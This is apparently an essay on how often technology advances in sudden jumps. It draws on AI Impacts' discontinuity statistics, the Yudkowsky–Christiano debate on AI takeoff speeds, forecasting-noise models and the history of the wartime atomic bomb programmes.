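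The speed record for crossing the ocean belongs to the fastest vehicle that can cover the whole distance. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles per hour, a speed the best liners averaged by 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The record jumped in 1919 because aeroplanes finally had enough range to cross, so sixteen years of progress in their speed counted all at once.

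The intercontinental missile was a bigger jump because a ballistic missile's range depends on its speed. It coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45° with speed v lands at a distance R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is v/√2, or √(gR/2). For a range of 1,600 miles, that is about 8,000 miles per hour, which agrees with Grace's figure of about 7,000 knots. Nobody could have built a slow ballistic missile with intercontinental range. When the Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, the shortest time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

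Grace argues that an observer could have forecast this leap, because rockets were improving faster than aircraft and the range needed to cross an ocean implied a speed far above the existing record. The formula gives a speed of about 2,800 miles per hour for a range of 200 miles, which was roughly the range of the German V-2 rocket of 1944. Rockets were therefore much faster than aircraft long before they could cross the Atlantic. If rockets and aircraft had improved at the same rate, there would have been no leap.

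A threshold of this kind can therefore give years of lead time if someone is watching the right trend. Before December 1938 there was no such trend for fission, because nobody had a series of increasingly energetic nuclear reactions to extrapolate towards a bomb.

### Late understanding

*Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) uses a simple model to explain why progress is usually continuous. In the model, many possible projects get a little cheaper every year. People start each one as soon as it is worth the cost, so the projects they start are never worth far more than they cost. For example, if an invention is worth $100 million and the cost of developing it falls by 5% a year, an investor who is watching will start when the cost reaches $100 million. If nobody thinks of the invention for another thirty years, the cost will have fallen to about $21 million, and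 the first person to think of it will have a project worth almost five times its cost.

The model fails for nuclear weapons because investors can't watch a project that nobody has conceived. A few years before the bomb was built, most physicists thought it was impossible, so no government had considered and rejected the investment. As soon as people took the idea seriously, they judged it worth a significant share of national income.

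Superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, are a peaceful example. Physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found superconductivity near that limit in a ceramic, which was a surprising material to find it in. Researchers then tested similar compounds, and within a year they found one that superconducted at over 90 kelvin.

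### A surge of spending

Money can compress decades of progress into a few years, or pay for an extreme result that nobody had wanted before. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds and ran at a loss, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, thinks that many records for the size of ships and buildings came about this way, when somebody had the means and the desire to build something that existing methods and materials already allowed.

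Spending alone could not have produced the atomic bomb, since chemists with the same budget would still have been making explosives below the gap. But the bomb's minimum size may have encouraged the spending. Grace compares it to toothpaste sold only in large buckets. Someone who could buy a small tube would not pay for a bucket, but might if there were no tubes. The war also made governments willing to pay more for any weapon, and much more to have it soon. Grace sees no reason for Hahn and Strassmann's discovery to have come just before the largest war in history, so she attributes the timing to coincidence. She calls all these explanations speculative.

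If she is right, physics determined the size of the jump in explosive power, while late understanding and the war shortened the lead time. A small peacetime programme would have produced the same jump but given governments longer to prepare.

### Why most progress is gradual

People search hard for improvements on the measures they care about, and they usually find many small ones. Grace thinks this is why explosive power per kilogram jumped in 1945 but the cost of a given amount of explosive power showed no clear jump. Armies cared more about cost than about weight. She adds that the cost of delivery may have changed more abruptly, because one aircraft can carry a nuclear bomb, while the equivalent load of ordinary bombs takes a great many aircraft and crews, which cost far more than the explosives.

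First versions also tend to work badly. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first telegraph cable under the ocean took most of a day to carry a short message and failed after about three weeks. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not produce enough to save the first patient. Korzekwa, who collected these examples, explains that inventors reach a milestone most easily by focusing on one or two qualities and neglecting the rest. Alcock and Brown's aeroplane, a converted bomber, crash-landed in Ireland. Their flight was a jump in performance, but it did not give ordinary travellers a usable way to cross the ocean.

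Korzekwa considers the atomic bomb the clearest exception. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce material, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything. He thinks that without those constraints they would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon. He drew most of his examples from a list of suspected discontinuities, and he sees about a 50% chance that at least one of his general patterns is mostly wrong.

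Products with many parts should improve more smoothly than any single part. If a factory process has ten stages of equal length, making one stage instantaneous shortens the whole process by only 10%. By the same reasoning, the energy in fuel should improve less smoothly than the power of engines, and engine power less smoothly than the speed of cars. Grace finds the idea intuitive but notes that eight trends close to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps. The idea also offers little reassurance about bombs, because their effect depends overwhelmingly on one component.

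Hanson applies similar reasoning to whole economies and holds that innovation consists mostly of small steps. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 debate in which Hanson described each invention as a starting point for others, as gears were for the steam engine and the steam engine for the railway.

Hanson's argument is mathematically sound if advances are small and independent. If a field makes about 100 equal advances a year at random times, the yearly total will typically vary by about 10, or 10%. With 10,000 advances it will vary by about 1%, because the variation grows only with the square root of the number of advances. This averaging fails if one advance can be as large as all the others together. Hanson's argument therefore depends on how large the largest advances are, and a field that has progressed smoothly may not have had one that large yet.

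### Yudkowsky against Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI who had argued with Hanson in 2008, took up the argument again with Christiano. Their disagreement was mainly about AI, but both relied on claims about technology in general (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano makes two such claims in a later discussion with Ngo and colleagues: making something valuable generally takes a great deal of work, and larger rewards attract more people. If both are true, many people will have already searched any field where a breakthrough would matter and found the easy gains. Christiano still expects jumps in neglected fields. He would be surprised if research produced something worth vastly more than it cost, but not by a tenfold return in a case picked for its success.

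Yudkowsky replies that small changes in a design can have very large effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, in Chicago in 1942, it was already close to that point. Whether a reactor sustains itself depends on k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If a reactor starts with a million fissions, then after 10,000 rounds there are about 45 fissions per round if k is 0.999 and about 22 billion if k is 1.001. Yudkowsky says that a historian can always find a precursor, but that the precursor may have had almost none of the effect.

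His example illustrates a jump in performance better than a jump in usable capability. The Chicago reactor produced about half a watt on its first day, too little for practical use, and the first bomb test came more than two and a half years later. Crossing the threshold made the neutrons multiply but did not provide the fissile material or the design for a weapon.

Yudkowsky also doubts that people search as thoroughly as Christiano supposes. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", important facts that people could discover but few have. He argues that the Wright brothers worked on a small project at the edge of a large transport industry, and that the first reactor was just as marginal to military research. Christiano answers that few people had bothered to compete with the Wrights because their aeroplane needed a great deal of improvement before it mattered. The atomic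 bomb partly supports both views. Fission was a secret in Thiel's sense until the end of 1938, but turning it into a weapon took a huge industrial effort.

Other participants argued over how much we can learn about something truly new from the history of technology. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger imagined an alien who tells people in 1800 that new physics will one day let them build bombs able to level cities. Bensinger thinks the chance that the first such bomb would destroy the whole Earth depends on the bomb's physics, and that past increases in the size of ships and buildings are almost irrelevant. The AI researcher Rohin Shah would still start from history. If one technology in twenty had made a comparable leap, he would begin with a probability of about 5% and revise it substantially once he learned that the physics was new.

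Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worried about applying Bensinger's reasoning consistently. Many start-ups claim to be on the verge of transforming an industry, and these claims also depend on physical facts that outsiders don't know. If each deserved more than a 5% chance, far more should have succeeded. Thiel has backed many companies with ambitious plans for physical technology, and Karnofsky thinks none has come close to achieving them.

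Bensinger and Shah both accept that detailed knowledge should outweigh a historical average, so they differ mainly over what to believe without such knowledge. In early 1938 nobody knew the relevant details about uranium, so a forecaster could have used only an average. By mid-1939 physicists had much better evidence than any average.

The 5% figure is uncertain. A commenter on the discussion by Christiano and colleagues reviewed the histories of 50 technologies and judged that 12, or 24%, plausibly contained a big discontinuity. Shah thought 24% was reasonable as the chance of a jump at some time in a field's history, but pointed out that a jump at one particular moment is much less likely. The commenter's judgements were quick and qualitative, and Shah disputed several of them.

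### Predictions that data could test

Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology, but they had trouble finding one on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky explained that both of them forecast the near future by extending straight lines where they can. Another year of ordinary progress in batteries or solar panels is therefore little evidence for either man's view over the other's.

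Christiano's view implies that jumps become rarer as more people and money go into improving a measure. The jumps that do happen should mostly be in small fields or in qualities few people care about. A researcher could test this view by comparing the size of each jump with the spending that preceded it. Repeated jumps on measures that large industries were already trying hard to improve would count against it.

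Yudkowsky expects that important inventions often have no slightly worse predecessor with nearly as much effect. For instance, he says that no digital currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions appeared a year before it. To test his view fairly, researchers would have to choose the inventions before looking for predecessors, because famous stories of sudden success are not a random sample. His view would look much weaker if most of the inventions had a predecessor with at least a tenth of their impact.

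If thresholds explain many jumps, records from before each jump should show the new technology improving steadily below the level at which it became useful, as aircraft and rockets did. Grace leaves open how common this pattern is. She also suggests measuring the sizes of all the steps in a trend, including the small ones. Hanson's averaging should hold if steps become rare quickly enough as their size increases. If they become rare only slowly, a single advance can outweigh all the others, and decades of smooth progress would be poor evidence that the next step will be small.

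## Statistics: how often technology jumps

Whether one advance can outweigh decades of small ones depends on how large the largest steps are. To find out, researchers at AI Impacts began collecting historical records of progress in 2015, and Grace summarised the results in April 2020. She gives the number of technological trends as 37 at the start of her summary and 38 at the end. The percentages below are based on 38, which is also the number in the results table of AI Impacts (2015).

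### From a record to a number of years

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt change by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering payment for examples, and searching Google for images of graphs with sudden rises. They then looked for measures with usable historical data, which left them a good deal of choice. For cotton gins, which remove seeds from cotton, they could have used the cotton cleaned per minute in a laboratory, the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost, or the number of injured workers. They favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had easily collected data. They left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

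For each new record, a researcher decided what the earlier trend had been, usually a straight line or exponential growth, and measured the jump against that trend. The calculation subtracts the years that have passed since the previous record, so a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth at once scores zero.

The group called a jump moderate if it equaled 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it equaled more. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. On his second voyage, in 1493, Columbus crossed the Atlantic faster than he had in 1492, a jump of 1,465 years by the formula. The researchers did not count this jump as robust because the earlier trend consisted of only his first voyage and one crossing around the year 1000.

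### The bomb in years and in dollars

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by their relative effectiveness factor, the number of kilograms of TNT that do the work of one kilogram of the explosive. It puts early gunpowder at 0.5 in about the year 800, and the best chemical explosive before the atomic bomb at 1.85 in 1942. The factor had doubled 1.9 times in 1,142 years, or once every 605 years. The Nagasaki bomb had a factor of about 4,500, another 11.25 doublings. At the old rate these would have taken about 6,800 years, which the paper rounds to 7,000.

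The exact number means little, but nuclear weapons count as a large jump by all of these estimates. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* gives about 6,000 years for the same jump. Drawing a straight line through the two early points would have given nearly four million years, and excluding early gunpowder would still have given more than 3,000.

The size of a jump in years also depends on how slow the earlier trend was. The George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931, nearly doubled the record for the longest span, a jump of about 130 years of progress. In 1957 a rocket shot pellets into space, and within a day they rose to more than 600 times the previous altitude record. This counts as only 35 years of progress because rockets had already been raising the record quickly.

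The jump in explosives disappears when the measure is cost. AI Impacts estimated the price of the explosive power of one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| First atomic bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| First atomic bombs, average including development | $111,000 |
| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

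The average is the $20 billion cost of the Manhattan Project divided by the nine bombs built by 1946, each with the explosive power of about 20,000 tons of TNT. The figure for the cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote. Before take-off for Nagasaki, an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, if he knew what the bomb cost. Sweeney answered about $25 million, which is $335 million in 2014 dollars.

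The jump vanishes because the new material's high cost offset its greater power. About 90% of the project's money went on factories and fissile material. Weight for weight, the first bombs were 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, but making another one cost about 7,200 times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the atomic bomb's relative cost, since the price of TNT leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. The researchers also had no long series of explosives prices, so they could not express any change in years of progress.

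If the rough figure for 2013 is right, nuclear explosive power became about forty times cheaper over nearly seventy years. Bombs suddenly became powerful enough for one aircraft to destroy a city, but on these figures the cost of explosive power, which determined how many cities a government could afford to threaten, fell over decades.

### Ten large jumps

The researchers found ten events that caused large robust discontinuities:

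| Year | Event | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | Tallest structure | 8,500 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Ship size | 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,100 |
| 1866 | Second working transatlantic cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,300 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon | Greatest altitude reached | 230 |
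| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 350 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | 130 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power by weight | 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Another five events caused moderate robust jumps, and 48 caused departures that were not clear enough to count as robust. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one large robust jump. These large jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or about one a year across a thousand such trends. Grace reports that on average they supplied 14% of all the progress in a trend.

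Few of the ten large jumps endangered anyone. Nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles threatened whole societies, the missiles mainly because they could carry nuclear warheads. The Paris Gun shelled Paris from 75 miles away, but its shells were small and inaccurate and its barrel wore out quickly. A tall pyramid and a long bridge threatened no one. If every large jump had the same chance of threatening a whole society, two in ten would be consistent with a chance anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Even that range is unreliable, because the researchers chose several of the measures for their connection with weapons.

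The early entries rest on thin data. Grace takes the tallest structure before the pyramids to be a 13-metre Mesopotamian temple platform, but she suspects that the temple on top added about another 13 metres. If the record was really 26 metres, the Pyramid of Djoser is still a large jump, but it represents about 1,800 years of progress instead of 8,500.

The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depends on the shape of the curve used for the earlier trend. Royal Navy ships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for all ships, had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it becomes infinitely steep at a particular date. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of this curve. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who independently checked some of the group's work, found a similar problem with a 1931 record for travelling round the world. In *Discontinuous Progress*, he estimates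 the jump at 11 years using one model and 40.5 using another. Grace would be surprised if better data added or removed more than three of the ten events.

### Features, performance and changes of pace

Jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns. AI Impacts counted an average of 4.6 jumps of all kinds per trend in this group, and 11 of its 16 trends had a large one. The six trends that came closer to measuring a product's overall performance had two jumps in total, neither large.

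The difference fits the idea that when people care about a measure, they find the easy improvements early, but six trends are weak evidence. Even if 39% of all performance trends contained a large jump, a sample of six would include no trends with one about one time in twenty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on the dangers of advanced AI, uses the study to argue that large jumps are rare in "highly optimized domains". The study only weakly supports this claim, because Grace lists whether jumps become rarer when people put more effort into a measure as an open question.

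Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those, a sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the ceramic superconductor of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace made this count quickly and advises checking it before relying on it. If it holds, a jump suggests that more fast progress will follow.

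A technology can start improving much faster without any measured jump. The land speed record rose by about 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-powered cars and by 164 a year afterwards. When the researchers compared each record with the average rate since the first, they found no jump equal to at least ten years of progress at that rate. When they split the history into several shorter trends, they found four such jumps.

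Fame was a poor guide to which inventions caused jumps. AI Impacts estimated that Eli Whitney's cotton gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in output per worker. In the same analysis, two obscure earlier gins seemed to be over a thousand years ahead, though perhaps only because records from the time are so poor.

### A less selective sample

AI Impacts looked for jumps, so its 32% is too high for technology in general. Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He read about 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, including those in aviation, printing, radar and nuclear weapons. Those 12 are 24% of the 50 technologies, the figure that Shah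 disputed.

Sempere guessed that about a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for large robust ones. That would be 4 technologies in 50, or 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' own figure. He also estimated that the jumps took an average of 88 years to arrive, leaving out printing and counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. That is a chance of roughly 1% a year, but only for technologies that did eventually jump. He multiplied it by a 10% chance that a technology ever has a large robust jump and got about 0.1% a year.

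Sempere's 0.1% matches AI Impacts' figure, but the agreement counts for less than it seems to, because he guessed the one third and measured whole technologies, while the group measured particular trends. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had examined eight of the 50 technologies and found large robust jumps in three. The researcher also noted that a broad field such as robotics contains many technologies, so it has many more chances of a jump than a narrow one such as condoms.

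Sempere's method also rests on quick personal judgements. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, records a big discontinuity for aviation because he considers the Wright brothers more analytical and capable than anyone before them. AI Impacts found no jump in airspeed records until 1956, and that jump equalled only 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. Both can be right, since the Wrights achieved controlled flight without going especially fast. Sempere also sees a big jump in printing, where AI Impacts found no robust one. He thinks that by requiring a clear earlier trend, AI Impacts excludes real jumps for which little data survives.

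### What ordinary noise allows

Progress varies from year to year even when nothing remarkable happens, so some apparent jumps must be noise. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured this variation in the cost of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They modelled cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

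Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when a technology gets cheaper, and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation K. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so the effect of a bad year persists. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had noisier costs, with K roughly equal to 0.02 − 0.76μ. For costs that fall by about 10% a year, μ is −0.10 and K is 0.096, so one year's noise is typically almost as large as one year's progress.

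They then imagined themselves at many past dates and made 8,212 forecasts, each based on only the five latest yearly changes. Suppose someone estimates the trend from m years of data and forecasts τ years ahead. The typical error is K × √(τ + τ²/m). The first term is the accumulated noise, and the second arises because the forecaster has misjudged the trend and drifts further off each year. Dividing the error by the yearly rate of improvement converts it into AI Impacts' unit, years of progress. With m = 5, the results are:

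| Yearly improvement | Typical error one year ahead | Typical error ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 5 years |
| 1% | 3 years | 15 years |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 114 years |

Noise can therefore produce a ten-year jump fairly easily when a trend is slow or when many years separate the records, and some of the moderate and non-robust jumps may be only noise. Noise is much less likely to explain a hundred-year jump, which over a ten-year gap would be about 19 times the typical error on a trend of 10% a year and nearly seven times on a trend of 1% a year. If errors follow a bell curve, even the smaller of these would occur less than once in ten billion forecasts.

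Chemical explosives had improved by only about 0.1% a year, slower than any technology Farmer and Lafond kept in their sample, so the last row of the table is an extrapolation. It suggests that a hundred-year jump in explosives would have been unremarkable. The actual jump of nearly 7,000 years was about 60 times the typical error, so noise cannot account for it. For comparison, the price of a watt of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while explosive power by weight rose by a slightly larger factor between 1942 and 1945.

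Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of "heavy tails", meaning more extreme surprises than a bell curve would produce. Breaks in the trends did occur, but they were "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". This seems to contradict AI Impacts, but the sample is too small to settle this. The 53 series cover about 1,000 years in total. At a rate of 0.1% a year, they would contain one large jump on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. Farmer and Lafond also measured cost, on which even the atomic bomb showed no jump. Most of the technologies they studied were industrial chemicals.

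*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product manufacturers have made. When one method was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Production data therefore does not necessarily make surprises easier to foresee.

### Small steps in electronic components

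The newest data come from one industry but are far more detailed. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used about 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. For each capability, such as memory chip speed, they calculated the level that only the top 1% of each year's products reached. They counted an advance whenever the record for this level rose by more than about 26% from one observation to the next.

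A close study of 29 capabilities found 63 bursts of advance, 49 of which (78%) lasted a single year. On average, 79% of the improvement in the three years starting with an advance came in the first year. Part of that concentration is due to the method, because every three-year window had to begin with a big step. The result still suggests that progress that looks smooth over long periods often consists of short steps separated by years of little change.

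These bursts are tiny compared with the nuclear jump of 1945. When M'Hamdi and Jeong raised the threshold from 1.26-fold to about 2.5-fold, the number of bursts fell from 63 to 18. Doubling the required size therefore cut the number by a factor of 3.5. If that pattern held for larger sizes, about one burst in 850,000 would be as large as the nuclear jump. But 18 bursts in a mature industry provide almost no evidence about such extremes. The components also all use well-understood physics, so the data could not show what happens when someone finds a new source of energy.

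The two researchers also tried to predict the advances. For 204 capabilities, they compared a simple model based on each capability's own history with one that added twenty facts about the market, including how many products were on sale and how manufacturers competed. The extra facts made the forecasts worse. When the larger model predicted a 20 to 30% chance of an advance, an advance happened only 11% of the time. The researchers had no data on prices or sales, which might have improved the forecasts.

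### Jumps without a trend

A commenter on Sempere's survey argued that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is nearly useless for judging risk, because with enough hindsight a researcher can find some measure on which almost anything was smooth. The commenter suggested asking instead whether the effects were sudden for other groups who had to make decisions. For example, the Aztecs encountered European ships suddenly, even though those ships had improved gradually over centuries.

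Sempere defended his count by replying that he had not looked for smooth measures, and that he had counted radar as a jump even though engineers improved it through several versions during the war. But the commenter is right about danger, because a technology that some people develop slowly can suddenly endanger others when it reaches them.

AI Impacts' method can also miss a capability with no history, because the researchers normally needed at least two earlier records to measure a jump. Nuclear weapons qualified because they were explosives, which people had made for a thousand years. The discovery of fission in December 1938 is not among the ten events because it had not yet set a record on any of the group's scales.

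## History: what stood between fission and the bomb

The discovery of fission set no record on any of AI Impacts' scales, but by 1941 the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all had programmes to use it. All five knew of the same published result, but only the United States had a bomb by 1945. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) treats the five programmes as a kind of natural experiment and asks which obstacles delayed each one.

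### Two routes to a bomb

Ord maps what a country needed. At the top level, it needed the basic ideas of fission and the chain reaction, a major commitment from its government, and a working bomb. The bomb could use either uranium-235, which engineers have to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which forms in a nuclear reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Some steps, such as separating uranium, can be done in several ways, while others have no substitute.

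A project with many required steps can easily fail even if each step is likely to succeed, and trying a second route offsets some of that risk. Suppose a route has six required steps and a country has a 90% chance of completing each one, independently of the others. It then has a 53% chance of finishing the route. If it can afford to try two such routes, its chance of finishing at least one rises to 78%. The United States could afford both routes, and it also tried several ways of separating uranium at once.

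Ord grades the steps by difficulty. Almost any major power could complete an easy step within a year, while some powers failed at a medium step or lost years on it. His hardest grade covers both many years of scientific research worldwide and the largest industrial project to that date.

Once physicists knew about fission, the idea of a chain reaction came easily. In the previous six years only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of it. After the news of fission spread in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each thought of it within about a week. By the end of April, the German war office had a secret nuclear project.

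### Three slow years in America

Governments were slower to commit substantial funding. Germany gave its programme moderate support in 1939, Britain in 1940 and Japan in 1941. Japan soon had about 100 researchers. The Soviet Union had an official programme from 1939 but gave it much lower priority when Germany invaded in 1941. Soviet support reached a moderate level only in 1943, when the programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

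President Roosevelt took an interest in October 1939, but the American programme spent three years under a badly run committee with little money. In 1941 the British sent a report on how a bomb might work and what it would cost. The committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and both men pressed the case in Washington. Szilard later said that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and award it first to Oliphant.

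In September 1942 the government put General Leslie Groves in charge and gave the project top priority. American spending rose from about $15 million over the previous three years to about $1.8 billion over the next three.

In April 1942, German physicists showed that an experimental reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. But the German army had already decided to concentrate on weapons that would be ready sooner, and it withdrew from the country's nuclear programme. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the programme's entire wartime budget at about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate.

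Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, so it cannot be said to have failed at one. In their view, the German scientists never understood how an atomic bomb would work, and nobody asked them for an analysis that could have informed a decision. The historian Mark Walker, whom they call the leading authority on the subject, thinks that whether Germany tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. He says the German state never made the industrial effort, but the scientists did what they could with the resources they had. Popp and colleagues agree about the state but not about the scientists. On either account, the German case is weak evidence of how hard it was to finish a bomb, because Germany never built the factories.

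### Mistakes that nobody rechecked

Wrong assumptions delayed several programmes by years. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily than fast ones, so physicists at first imagined a bomb that used slow neutrons. It would not have worked, because the heat of the reaction would have pushed the uranium apart before much of it had split. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, worked out in early 1940, apparently within a few days, that a bomb would need fast neutrons. Physicists in the American programme didn't consider the idea for two years, until the British explained it to them. Soviet physicists also found it, but the Germans seem not to have.

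A reactor that runs on natural uranium does need slow neutrons, so it contains a moderator, which slows them without absorbing too many. The obvious layout is an even mixture of uranium and moderator. Soviet physicists considered only this layout, and in 1940 they calculated that it would need uranium enriched in uranium-235, which made the reactor impractical. Fermi and Szilard had already realized in July 1939 that an even mixture was inefficient. According to Ord, the Soviets corrected the mistake only in 1943, when spies reported that British and American reactors would run on natural uranium. They found a better layout almost immediately. The Germans did most of their experiments with another inefficient layout and first tried the better one in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops overran them.

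The best-known mistake concerns graphite, a form of carbon that can serve as a moderator. In Ord's account, British and German measurements wrongly made graphite look unsuitable. The Americans corrected the British, but the Germans kept relying on the alternative, heavy water. Their main source was a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks graphite's quality should not have been hard to measure, and the Germans' real failure was never checking their result.

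Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. The usual story comes largely from Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme. After the war he blamed his colleague Walther Bothe, who had measured the graphite in January 1941, supposedly with air between the blocks. In Park and colleagues' computer simulation of the experiment, only 1% air more than doubled the apparent absorption of neutrons. But when they corrected Bothe's data with modern values, the absorption was within 1% of what they expected from the impurities that another German physicist had measured in the same graphite. This rules out air gaps.

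Bothe and Fermi both used a value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons that was about a fifth too low. EPJ H's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* adds that their tests in January 1941 were equally discouraging and put both men off graphite. Later that year the Americans found an exceptionally pure raw material for graphite in Pennsylvania. The German manufacturer had used imported American material until January 1940, and its graphite contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any that Fermi's group considered. Park and colleagues conclude that Bothe was right to call German graphite impractical, which suggests that the Germans were held back more by poor material than by a lack of ideas.

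The Soviet Union and Japan were also short of uranium. Soviet troops found some in defeated Germany, and the head of the Soviet programme said this brought his first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

### What the money bought

The uranium bomb was comparatively easy to design, but the two isotopes of uranium are chemically identical, so separating them took enormous factories. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium much more cheaply. But after committing to plutonium, the Americans discovered that the uranium bomb's simple design would not work with it. They needed implosion, in which explosives drive the material inwards, and this was so hard that Ord doubts they could have finished in time without three particular experts. He suggests that they might have abandoned plutonium if they had foreseen the problem.

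It took 6.5 years to get from the discovery of fission to the use of the bomb. The American programme cost $1.83 billion over that time, roughly what the country spent on nine days of war. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of gross domestic product. Ord gives these shares of the cost:

| Expense | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly separating uranium) | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington (making plutonium) | 20% |
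| Special materials and heavy water | 6% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (designing the bombs) | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Bombers and training | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |

At least 80% of the money therefore went on making fissile material. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944, almost one in a thousand people in the country. Working conditions were bad and many people left, so about half a million worked on the project at some point. Construction took about two thirds of both the money and the labour.

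Popp and colleagues describe the scale of the work at Oak Ridge. One plant separated uranium with giant magnets whose coils contained more than 12,000 tons of silver on loan from the US Treasury. The plant's electricity alone cost nearly $8 million, about twice the budget of the whole German programme. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was using close to 1% of the electricity generated in the United States.

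Ord divides the work into "insight" and "grind", though he accepts that most tasks lie between the two. Insight is sudden progress by a few highly talented people, such as a new theory. Grind is steady progress that a government can achieve with money and less skilled labour. Research and design made up only 8% of the cost, but Ord warns that this figure understates how much insight mattered, because no government could have produced many more first-rate physicists in 6.5 years. American universities and Nazi persecution gave the United States a head start. Soon after Hitler came to power, 14 physicists and chemists who had won or would later win a Nobel Prize left Germany.

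More work could not make up for a missing insight. The Soviet Union could have doubled the staff working on a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator and still had no reactor. An insight could also save a great deal of work, as the idea of using plutonium did. The uranium route cost about three times as much and produced fewer bombs.

### How much the discovery decided

There is a good case that the discovery of fission was decisive. No government could have built an atomic bomb in 1937, however much it spent, because nobody knew what to build. On Ord's map, every route to a bomb depends on fission. Governments also reacted quickly to the discovery, and all five powers had programmes within three years.

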